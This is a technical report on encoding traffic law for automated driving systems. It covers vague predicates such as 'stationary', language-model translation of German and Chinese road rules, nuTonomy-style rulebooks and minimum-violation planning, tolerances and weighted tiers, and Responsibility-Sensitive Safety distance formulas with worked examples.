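The logical structure of a traffic rule can be easy to write down, but its predicates are hard to define, even one as apparently simple as "stationary". The obvious definition in signal temporal logic is that the vehicle's speed has stayed below 0.1 metres per second for the past T seconds. If T is 5, the last car in a queue at a red light counts as stationary, so a rule that permits passing stationary vehicles would let an automated driving system (ADS) pull out to pass the whole queue. Setting T to 60 excludes most red lights, but the ADS will then wait a minute behind every delivery van, and a queue held at roadworks for more than a minute will still count as stationary.

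Rule 129 of the Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid centre line, where necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle. Rules 114 and 123 both use "stationary" for queuing traffic, so the translator has to add a condition to rule 129 that the vehicle is not queuing.

Queuing needs its own definition. A vehicle might count as queuing if another is less than 10 metres in front of it. But a van parked behind a parked car would also meet that definition, and a tall van can hide whatever is in front of it. A sensible developer would use several clues to estimate the probability that the van is parked, and let the car pass once that reaches, say, 95%. The decision then depends mostly on the estimate and the threshold, and the logic only records the result.

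German courts have settled some of these questions. The test set used by Zin and colleagues consists of 20 rules drawn from German court decisions on the solid white line. One rule bars a driver from crossing the line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped in the carriageway to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left. The British equivalent is a car waiting to turn right, which is stationary in the ordinary sense of the word, so the bare wording of rule 129 would let a driver cross the line to pass it. Another German rule allows crossing "only in exceptional cases", so the translator still has to decide which cases qualify, much as with rule 129.

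In the Netherlands, passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden seems to depend on a tacit exception. Prakken gives this manoeuvre, when nothing is coming, as an example of behaviour that is illegal but socially acceptable. He concludes that law should guide a self-driving car without wholly governing it, since convention and common sense sometimes override a rule. A perfect translation of each country's traffic law would therefore produce a British car that passes the vehicle and a Dutch car that waits behind it, though careful drivers in the two countries probably do much the same thing.

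### Language models as translators

Translating traffic law by hand is slow, and each change in the law requires more translation, so researchers have tried using language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes an early system, TR2MTL, that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic, with a person involved in the process.

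Zin and colleagues wanted to do without that person. They gave GPT-4.1 the 20 German rules in English and asked it to translate them into Prolog, using three methods. Two methods included 19 worked examples, one with the rules in ordinary English and the other with the rules in a stilted, more logical English. The third gave no examples but required the model to identify who may do what and when, describe the road scene, write the logic and explain it. People then judged whether each translation ran and was faithful to the rule.

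| Method | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Step by step, no examples | 15 (75%) |
| Ordinary English, 19 examples | 12 (60%) |
| Logical English, 19 examples | 11 (55%) |

The step-by-step method got four rules right that the ordinary-English method got wrong, and the reverse was true of one rule. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the step-by-step method is better. Every method also had human help, in the form of a list of 60 predicates taken from earlier manual translations.

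Given ordinary English, the model mistakenly wrote "and" for "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, so the rule would apply only to a lane marked for both. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. For "stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in "until". For a safe distance, it wrote a predicate called "safe_distance" but gave no number.

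Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale with Chinese law in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They split five official documents into 310 provisions and tagged each one with the features of the scenes it covers, such as a T-junction or a work zone. A provision applies when the scene has all of its tags. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then rewrote the applicable provisions as lists of things the car must and must not do.

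Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct tags when matching provisions to scenes, but only 19% of the tags it proposed were correct. For example, it added "intersection" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights, even if the text had no such limit. After Jian and colleagues trained a short prompt for each tag, the share of proposed tags that were correct rose to 76%, and the share of correct tags found barely changed. The final requirements were scored from 0 to 1 on how many words they shared with a reference answer written by people. They scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, against 0.364 and 0.390 for the best rival methods. This is a crude test of whether a requirement is legally correct, because an instruction to give way to traffic from the left shares nearly all its words with one to give way to traffic from the right.

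Jian and colleagues also built a monitor from their rules and ran it in 20 self-driving systems at a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic added. They found that 17 of the 20 systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The 15 test scenarios were meant to provoke violations, so the result does not show how often the systems would break the rules in ordinary driving, but it does suggest that many research systems interpret road markings poorly. Jian and colleagues accept that safety may sometimes justify temporarily departing from a rule, but leave how to allow this to future work.

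Neither study used a leading model, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". But a better model will not find a number for a safe distance if the legal text does not contain one. Supplying a figure anyway is arguably worse than leaving a blank, because a reviewer can see when a number is missing.

### Vague terms, conflicts and unwritten exceptions

Prakken offers a partial solution to the problem of vague terms. He argues that a car needs only a policy that complies with a term, not the term's full meaning. For example, Dutch law forbids full-beam headlights when following another vehicle "at a short distance". An ADS that dips its lights whenever there is a vehicle within 300 metres will comply without anyone having to define "a short distance". This solution works well where caution has almost no downside, and it probably handles a fair number of vague terms.

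Caution works less well where it breaks another rule. Prakken describes a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the speed at 25 mph for safety, but state law forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal movement of traffic. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act similarly forbids both endangering and impeding others. An ADS behind a stopped van may endanger others by passing it or impede them by waiting, so its developer needs a figure that balances the two, and no legislature has chosen one. Prakken suggests that government and industry develop standards together, possibly with insurers. An official digital highway code could include these standards, but agreeing on the figures is a kind of lawmaking, which translating the existing law was supposed to make unnecessary.

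Rules also conflict. Dutch law resolves many conflicts itself, for instance by giving temporary signs priority over permanent ones. But in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court had to settle a conflict between the general rules on giving way and the duty of drivers making special manoeuvres to give way to everyone, because no statute did. Collenette and colleagues noticed a similar implicit hierarchy in the British code, but they did not build it into their program or check whether its actions conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and clocks, and running several together to expose conflicts. This would help people who draft road rules, but someone would still have to decide which rule takes priority. Some developers prefer to start with that ranking.

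Tacit exceptions are even harder to translate because they are not written down. A literal translation of the 1835 ban on pavement driving would forbid swerving onto the pavement to avoid a child, and a translator who adds an exception is making law. Prakken concedes that the logic cannot identify the need for a new exception unless somebody has already programmed it in.

Sartor and colleagues address part of this problem by separating a violation from its consequences. They wrote the British rules on junctions in Logical English, which reads like formal English prose and converts into Prolog, and ran them in a simulation of three roads and two junctions. Software agents called monitors record possible violations, and others called validators then decide whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception. This helps with judging a drive afterwards, but the car still needs a way to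 determine beforehand whether to swerve.

Dutch criminal law has a general written exception to its rules. As Prakken describes it, a driver may break a rule if this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by driving safely through a red light to get a wounded passenger to hospital. A translator can add this exception to every formula as a single condition, "unless necessary to protect a legitimate interest", but the ADS would then have to determine how badly hurt the passenger is, how long the red light would delay the trip, and whether the junction is clear enough to justify the risk.

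## Ranking rules so that the least important one gives way

The Dutch exception lets a driver break a traffic rule to protect something more important, but it does not rank what is important. An ADS needs that ranking before it sets off. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy wrote one as a "rulebook", a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

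The weaker rule in a rulebook still applies when it conflicts with a stronger one, unlike a defeated rule in defeasible logic. If the car has to break the weaker rule, it does so by as little as possible.

### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

Each rule in a rulebook is a violation metric, a function r that gives every trajectory x a number r(x) ≥ 0. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse breach. The function may measure compliance with a traffic law, but it may equally measure discomfort or the length of the route. (Strictly, x covers the movements of everyone nearby as well as the car's own.)

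This scheme doesn't rule out any trajectory. Censi and colleagues point out that sometimes every option is catastrophic, and the car still has to take the least bad one. So the metric has to distinguish a small breach from a large one.

The simplest metric for a speed limit of 45 km/h returns 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it does not. If the car has to exceed the limit for a moment, slowing down again does not improve its score, which is already 1. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time the car spends above the limit. They also suggest an alternative metric, which multiplies this time by the car's greatest excess over the limit.

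Scoring speeding by time alone can rank two cars differently from scoring it by time multiplied by the excess speed. Where the limit is 45 km/h, a car that does 46 km/h for ten seconds scores 10 on time alone, and a car that does 90 km/h for nine seconds scores 9, which ranks it as better. If the metric includes the excess, the scores are 10 and 405. The speed limit doesn't specify what makes one violation worse than another, so the developer decides that by choosing the metric.

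If a metric records only whether the car hits a person, braking makes no difference to the metric once the car cannot avoid the collision. Censi and colleagues propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows as much as it can before the impact.

### Comparing trajectories

A rulebook's priority order is a pre-order, which means that one rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or two can be unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which extends the method to uncertain outcomes, gives the example of ranking collision avoidance above the correct use of turn signals.

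Ranking the rules also ranks the trajectories. A trajectory x is at least as good as y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Whenever x breaks a rule more badly than y does, x must do better than y on a more important rule. If the order puts all the rules in a single line, the car compares two trajectories on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

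Censi and colleagues work through an example, similar to the blocked-lane case, in which a stationary obstacle leaves a car just enough room to squeeze past. They consider four trajectories and, for simplicity, score three of the four rules as 0 or 1.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
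| c: cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: cross the line by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The clearance score is 1 if the car comes within a set distance of the obstacle. Blockage always ranks highest and path length lowest, so only the order of lane keeping and clearance remains to be decided.

| Ranking | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |
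| Clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |
| Neither above the other | c beats d, both beat a, and b beats a, but b is not comparable with c or d |

If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car stays in its lane and passes closer to the obstacle than the clearance rule allows. It crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. nuTonomy's planner produced the same two paths for a Renault Zoe research car when the engineers scored clearance by how many metres too close the car came, instead of as 0 or 1.

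If neither clearance nor lane keeping ranks above the other, trajectory b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and neither makes up for it on a higher rule. The only rule above clearance is blockage, on which they tie. The developer may then build a car that does either. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as a merit, since whoever writes the rulebook can leave open the details that do not matter to them. But squeezing past a van risks hitting someone who opens its door, and crossing the line risks meeting an oncoming car, so an authority probably ought to care which a car does.

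In the blocked-lane case, the car has no room to squeeze past, so it doesn't matter whether lane keeping or clearance ranks higher. The outcome depends on whether the blockage rule ranks above lane keeping. If it does, the car crosses the line straight away, provided this doesn't break a collision rule at the top of the list. If lane keeping ranks higher, the car waits until the van moves.

Many careful drivers would give the van a minute and then go around it, but neither ranking produces this behaviour. The invented cost formula, with its 44-second threshold, produced something like it. A rulebook can too, if blockage ranks above lane keeping and the blockage metric counts only the expected delay beyond a threshold the developer chooses, say 60 seconds. Waiting for a van that will leave in 50 seconds then scores zero for blockage, so the car stays in its lane.

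### From a shared rulebook to a particular car

A planner has to pick one trajectory, so somebody must eventually rank the rules that the rulebook left unranked. Censi and colleagues allow three ways of adding detail:

- Priority refinement ranks one rule above another where the order had left the question open, as with lane keeping and clearance.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding up their scores with positive weights.
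- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Engineers used aggregation for a car that had to change lanes before a junction when a stationary vehicle was in the way. They merged a penalty for changing lanes too near the junction with a penalty for turning away from the lane's direction, and the car's path depended on how heavily they weighted the turning penalty.

Censi and colleagues prove that none of the three operations can reverse a strict preference. If the original rulebook ranks x above y, so does the new one. Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom of the list could break this guarantee.

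The guarantee would let a country publish a base rulebook that manufacturers could extend without overturning any official priority. The base might rank human safety above everything else and traffic law above comfort. A manufacturer could then add its own comfort rules at the bottom and decide whatever the country had left open. Several countries could also share a base, each adding local rules such as which side of the road to drive on.

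Such a base rulebook would have to be short, because each level can only add rules beneath the last. A country could hardly rank driving on the left below passenger comfort, so the base would have to leave comfort out. If the country later wanted a new rule near the top, such as making way for ambulances, it would have to change the base. The base would also have to define the metrics, because a firm could set the required clearance at 10 centimetres and still obey a rulebook that ranks clearance highly but leaves the distance open. Censi and colleagues suggest learning that distance from driving data, which would make it depend on how closely local drivers already pass.

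nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Its engineers estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the rest of the order open to debate. If there are exactly twelve groups, the other eleven can go in nearly 40 million different orders. The public may not agree on one of them, but Censi and colleagues thought that regulation, after public debate, should fix the priorities that affect safety and liability, including whether avoiding a crash that is the car's own fault ranks above avoiding one that is somebody else's.

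### Planning when the car has to break something

Minimum-violation planning means choosing the trajectory that breaks the ranked rules least when no trajectory satisfies them all. nuTonomy did this by searching a graph of short movements that the car could string together. A car steers and brakes continuously, so later researchers tried to apply the ranking directly to the controls.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, used eight rules, among them clearance from pedestrians, staying in lane and keeping above a minimum speed. Their ranking lets rules share a rank but leaves no pair unranked. The software then works upwards from the bottom:

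1. It looks for steering and acceleration that satisfy every rule.
2. If it finds none, it lets the car break the lowest-ranked rules, penalises the size of the breach, and still enforces the rest.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest rank alone, then the lowest two ranks together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on up the list.

The software never relaxes the vehicle's limits, such as its maximum braking. It enforces a rule with a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the car may approach breaking the rule. For example, as the gap to a pedestrian shrinks towards the minimum, so does the speed at which the car may close it.

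Each small calculation usually took less than a hundredth of a second, but the car may have to do many of them. With n ranks, there are 2ⁿ combinations of ranks to relax: 8 for three ranks and 4,096 for the dozen groups that nuTonomy envisaged.

Xiao and colleagues scored different rules in different ways. The gap that the car must leave around a pedestrian grows with the car's speed, and the score for each pedestrian depends on the worst single moment, so a long safe drive cannot offset one near miss. The lane-keeping score is averaged over the whole drive, so a brief excursion is penalised less than a long one.

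One of Xiao and colleagues' simulations closely resembles the blocked-lane case. A parked vehicle stands ahead, another vehicle is moving nearby, and one of two pedestrians has just got out of the parked vehicle. The car could not satisfy every rule, so the software relaxed the minimum-speed rule, which ranked lowest, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was the best option under the ranking, but they remarked that it "might not be a desirable behavior". When they relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well, they obtained a trajectory in which the car left the lane and drove past.

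The researchers overrode their own ranking once they saw its effect. Swapping the two rules would not have helped much, because a car that ranks minimum speed above lane keeping will leave its lane to pass anything slow if it has the clearance.

The other obstacle was the speed of calculation. Planning with a strict ranking usually means solving one problem per rule. The software finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, holds it there while minimising the next score, and continues down the list. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) replaced this sequence with a single calculation. They sort the violations of each rule into numbered bands and combine the band numbers into one total, much as a decimal number combines hundreds, tens and units.

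In the paper's example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The total is 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
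| Keep to the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car chooses the option with the lowest total. A collision adds 32 to the total, and the worst possible scores on the other two rules add only 27 combined, so this choice always follows the ranking.

Halder and colleagues tried this with twelve rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The method took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan, against 4.9 seconds for solving the rules in sequence. The sequential method also failed to find any usable trajectory in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it did find one, the two methods' results were almost equally good. Even on a powerful workstation, 0.38 seconds per plan allows only two or three plans a second. In one scenario, the ranking put making way for an ambulance above staying in lane, and the simulated car moved aside and then returned to its lane.

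Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automatic check should approve each rule violation the planner deliberately chooses, and that the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if it does not get approval.

### When a centimetre decides

Under a strict ranking, even the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. Suppose lane keeping ranks above blockage, and the car can pass a stopped van only by putting a tyre 1 centimetre over the line. It will wait, even if the van has broken down and nobody is coming for it until tomorrow. If blockage ranks higher and its metric counts every second of delay, the car will go a metre over the line to save one second.

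Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories, where lower scores are better. The first scores 3.005 on a higher-ranked rule and 100 on a lower-ranked one, and the second scores 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking chooses the first because its score on the higher-ranked rule is 0.001 lower.

The same thing happens when engineers use a ranking to judge driving. Xiao and colleagues built a test that fails any trajectory if the software can find a better one. In the scene with the parked vehicle, a hand-drawn path scored 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, for coming too close to a moving vehicle, and 0.025 for leaving the lane. It failed because the software had found a path with no clearance breach, although that path scored slightly worse on lane keeping (0.028) and 0.742 for driving too slowly. Xiao's team conceded that the test might fail too many trajectories, and suggested giving close calls a "provisional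 pass" that would prompt further investigation.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In the invented example near the start of the report, passing the van carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision, while waiting carried none. If avoiding collisions ranks first and the metric is the probability of a collision, the car will never pass a van, or even drive at all, because all driving carries some risk. The developer therefore has to decide which risks are small enough to count as zero.

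An obvious remedy is a tolerance, so that tiny differences on a higher rule do not count. For example, the car could ignore any difference in lane keeping of 1 centimetre or less, and then prefer the shorter delay. However, a tolerance is harder to define than it sounds.

| Trajectory | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the line | 0 cm | 3 seconds |
| Cross slightly | 1 cm | 2 seconds |
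| Cross a little further | 2 cm | 1 second |

Crossing by 1 centimetre beats staying inside, because a 1-centimetre difference does not count and the delay is shorter. Crossing by 2 centimetres beats crossing by 1 for the same reason. But staying inside beats crossing by 2 centimetres, because a 2-centimetre difference does count. The preferences are circular, so the car has no best option.

The fixed bands that Halder and colleagues use prevent circular rankings, because every trajectory has a definite band. They give the example of treating 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit as equivalent, but 10 km/h over as much worse. When two trajectories fall in the same band, the next rule decides between them. But a small difference can still decide which trajectory ranks higher if it falls across a boundary. With a boundary at 5 centimetres, 4.9 and 5.1 centimetres count as different, while 0.1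 and 4.9 count as the same.

Bands can also reverse the result of a strict ranking. In the broken-down vehicle example, one path makes slightly more progress than another but strays further from the lane. A strict ranking selects the path with more progress, whereas the bands treat the two as equal on progress and select the one that strays less. That seems like the right answer, and it is the reason for having a tolerance. Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 simple test problems that narrower bands bring the results closer to the strict ranking, but narrower bands also make the choice sensitive to trivial differences again. Somebody has to choose the width of every band, because the ranking doesn't determine it. In their traffic tests, Halder and colleagues set the tolerance for collisions to zero.

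The other remedy is to go back to a weighted sum, in which a large enough breach of a minor rule can outweigh a tiny breach of a major one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as a special case of a rulebook, with all the rules ranked equally, though equal ranking does not determine the weights. Halder and colleagues object that good weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misread.

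Some compromises also can't be selected with any weights. Suppose three trajectories score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, the weights add up to 1, and the lowest total wins. The middle trajectory always totals 6, while at least one of the others totals 5 or less. A strict ranking would never choose the middle trajectory either. A ranking with a tolerance could, for instance by treating all scores up to 6 on the first rule as tied and letting the second rule decide.

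In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, tried to get most of the benefit of a ranking by using weights that are very far apart. They sorted nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights run from 100 million for safety down to 1 for efficiency, and each multiplies the square of the breach's size.

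Squaring greatly reduces the penalty for very small breaches. The penalty for going 1 millimetre past the safety margin at the road's edge is 100,000,000 × 0.001², or 100. The penalty for being 10 metres too close to another vehicle under the headway rule, which is in the efficiency tier, is 1 × 10², also 100. So the controller will give up a millimetre at the kerb to gain slightly more than 10 metres of headway, which a strict ranking would not allow but most drivers would think sensible. The method therefore cannot guarantee that a higher tier always takes priority. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their method as a "priority bias".

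In tests run only in simulation, on a workstation, half of the method's calculations took 28 milliseconds or less. With a time limit in place, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. In 150 scenes taken from real traffic, the controller complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules about as well, on average, as a replay of the human driver. It did 2 to 3 percentage points worse at staying on the drivable surface and within the speed limit, mostly in the hardest scenes.

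The controller also records how far it relaxes each rule at every step, so engineers can check afterwards which rule gave way. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that it relaxed the collision-avoidance distance on about 2.5% of steps and the speed limit, which ranks one tier lower, on 1.6%. Relaxing the distance does not mean that the car hit anything. The controller may also have relaxed the two rules in different scenes, so engineers would have to examine individual scenes to tell whether it wrongly put the speed limit ahead of the distance.

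## Calculating safety margins from stated assumptions

Rules that rank avoiding collisions first still need to define how close is too close, and they must leave out some tiny risks or the car could never drive. A safety envelope does both by setting the distances and speeds an ADS must keep, calculated from stated assumptions about what other road users might do. The ADS accounts for everything those assumptions allow and nothing else.

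The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they might harm others. Drivers can meet that duty only by making assumptions about everybody else. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from swerving into it, so requiring it to be safe against that would keep it off the road.

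RSS gives mathematical form to five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, which you may not take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as the model assumes it ever will. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that keeps the two from colliding:

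distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed and t the follower's response time. During the response time, the follower accelerates at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the leader brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The first term is the distance the follower covers at its original speed while responding, and the second is the extra distance it covers by accelerating. The third term is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, v + a × t. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which reduces the gap needed because the leader keeps moving forward as it brakes.

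In this example, one car follows another, both travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader may brake at 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the original speed while responding | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
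| Follower's stopping distance from 16 m/s | 32.0 m | 21.3 m |
| Less the leader's stopping distance | −14.1 m | −14.1 m |
| Safe distance | 25.7 m | 15.0 m |

Raising the assumed minimum braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared may let the same car follow more than 10 metres closer on the same road. This figure is the least braking the car must apply in an emergency, and it can be lower than the most its brakes can achieve. A developer who wants gentler stops for passengers can therefore choose a low figure and accept a longer gap.

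The two gaps equal 1.7 seconds and 1.0 second of travel. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), driver-assistance systems typically use a fixed rule of thumb such as two seconds, which would be 30 metres here. The formula looks more scientific than the rule of thumb, and it does respond properly to speed, but whoever chooses its parameters still has to judge how much caution is enough.

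The leader's braking raises the same problem. If B is too low, the follower may hit a car that brakes harder than the model allows. If B is infinite, the follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of almost 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this would make normal traffic impossible. They wanted regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. They also accepted different values for humans and machines, and for wet, icy and snowy roads.

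### What an obedient car can expect

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two vehicles are too close both lengthways and sideways. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, with a small allowance because no car holds a perfectly straight line. The "proper response" is what each vehicle must then do. During the response time, a follower may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the danger lasts.

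The proof that this works is short. Two cars can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation. At the moment they enter it, the gap between them is just long enough for the proper response to succeed. The follower therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without touching the leader, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, identifies its main attraction as turning a question about future safety into a condition the car can check now.

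The check also takes little computation, because the ADS works out its duty towards each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest. RSS therefore never requires a car to speed up for a tailgater, since that duty could conflict with a duty to brake for somebody in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the following-distance part in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

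If everyone on the road follows RSS, nobody collides. When only the ADS follows the rules, other vehicles can still hit it, and it can still hit a vehicle ahead that brakes harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the responsible party as whoever failed to make the proper response, so the promise that a car following RSS never causes a crash through its own fault is partly true by definition. A court could assign fault differently, for instance because the developer had chosen an unreasonably low B.

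The same authors describe a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. An ADS follows another car at a safe distance, the other car swerves at the last moment round a stationary vehicle, and the ADS runs into that vehicle. To be able to stop in time, the ADS would have to keep its full braking distance from the car in front, about 45 metres at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s². They considered that gap too long for a motorway, so RSS lets the ADS assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. The swerving driver broke that assumption but was not in the crash.

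The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly. The ADS must then take evasive action if it can without breaching its duties to anyone else. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* requires the car to veer into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks the rules on lane lines or shoulders. This answers the Law Commissions' question about swerving more directly than most of their respondents did. The developer must still decide how likely it must be that the space is empty before the ADS swerves into it.

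### Right of way and people out of sight

A green light gives a car priority over traffic facing a red one, but under RSS it doesn't entitle the car to hit a vehicle stuck in the junction. Priority only changes who has to yield while there is still time to do so.

The same principle applies to pedestrians. Suppose a woman is standing at a crossing with a red signal against her. Under RSS, the ADS may pass at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay where she is. If she steps out while the ADS is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out when it is closer than that and the car hits her, the ADS is not responsible under RSS. Many careful drivers would slow down if they noticed her looking at her phone, but RSS does not require the ADS to do so.

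On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and the margins depend on assumptions about how fast a person can move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a standing pedestrian a response time of 0.5 seconds and limit her acceleration and braking to 2 m/s². This produces a circle with a 50-centimetre radius around her, and a car must always be able to stop outside it. For somebody running at 10 km per hour, they give roughly 15 metres in the direction of travel, but the formula used for the standing pedestrian gives about 5 metres.

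The ADS also needs an assumption about the speed of road users it cannot see. If it had to allow for a car approaching at any speed from behind a building, it could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden road users move no faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. Once the ADS can see them, the usual duties apply. It may likewise assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out faster than the limit, so the developer's choice of limit determines how slowly the ADS passes the parked car.

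Koopman and colleagues point out that treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to jump out would stop traffic permanently. They suggest varying the assumption with the context. The estimated chance of a child running out would be low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the road would make the car slow to a crawl. A good driver thinks this way too, but a developer has to think of the ball beforehand and attach a probability to it.

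### Where the numbers come from

Software that calculates RSS distances is freely available, but it does not come with authoritative parameter values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the documentation for its RSS library, describes the values it gives as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

The engineering association IEEE published the industry's main standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account. It does not set values for these assumptions, so a developer must choose, for example, how hard to assume the car in front can brake. Developers can apply the standard to safety models other than RSS, which it does not require. According to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard excludes errors in perception and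 prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

The working group has since added two documents. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, covers how to pick relevant scenarios, update assumptions as a scene develops, and find values or ranges for them. The amendment IEEE 2846a covers more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) announced in its May status report that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The group then had eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators sometimes attended as observers, whereas the inventors of RSS had wanted regulators to make the decision.

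A developer can also estimate the assumptions from recorded traffic. Suppose drivers at 15 m/s usually leave 20 metres, with everything else as in the worked example. The formula gives exactly 20 metres if the follower brakes at about 4.9 m/s², so a fit would choose that value. But braking of 6 m/s² with a response time of 0.73 seconds also gives 20 metres, and the developer cannot tell from the recorded gaps which pair is right. And if most drivers on a road follow too closely, the fitted braking value will be high and the model will treat their gaps as safe.

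Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, developed a method for fitting RSS to recordings of ordinary driving, which they treat as evidence of what human drivers regard as safe and comfortable. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from vehicles' past movements, but its designers chose the 0.8-second response time for motorways themselves.

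Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used near-misses instead. They took 200 events from a Shanghai driving study in which one vehicle cut in front of another and the time to collision (the time until the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) fell below 3 seconds. They recreated each event in a simulator to calibrate and evaluate RSS. Near-misses are useful for testing whether a model responds too late, but of little use for testing whether it is too cautious the rest of the time.

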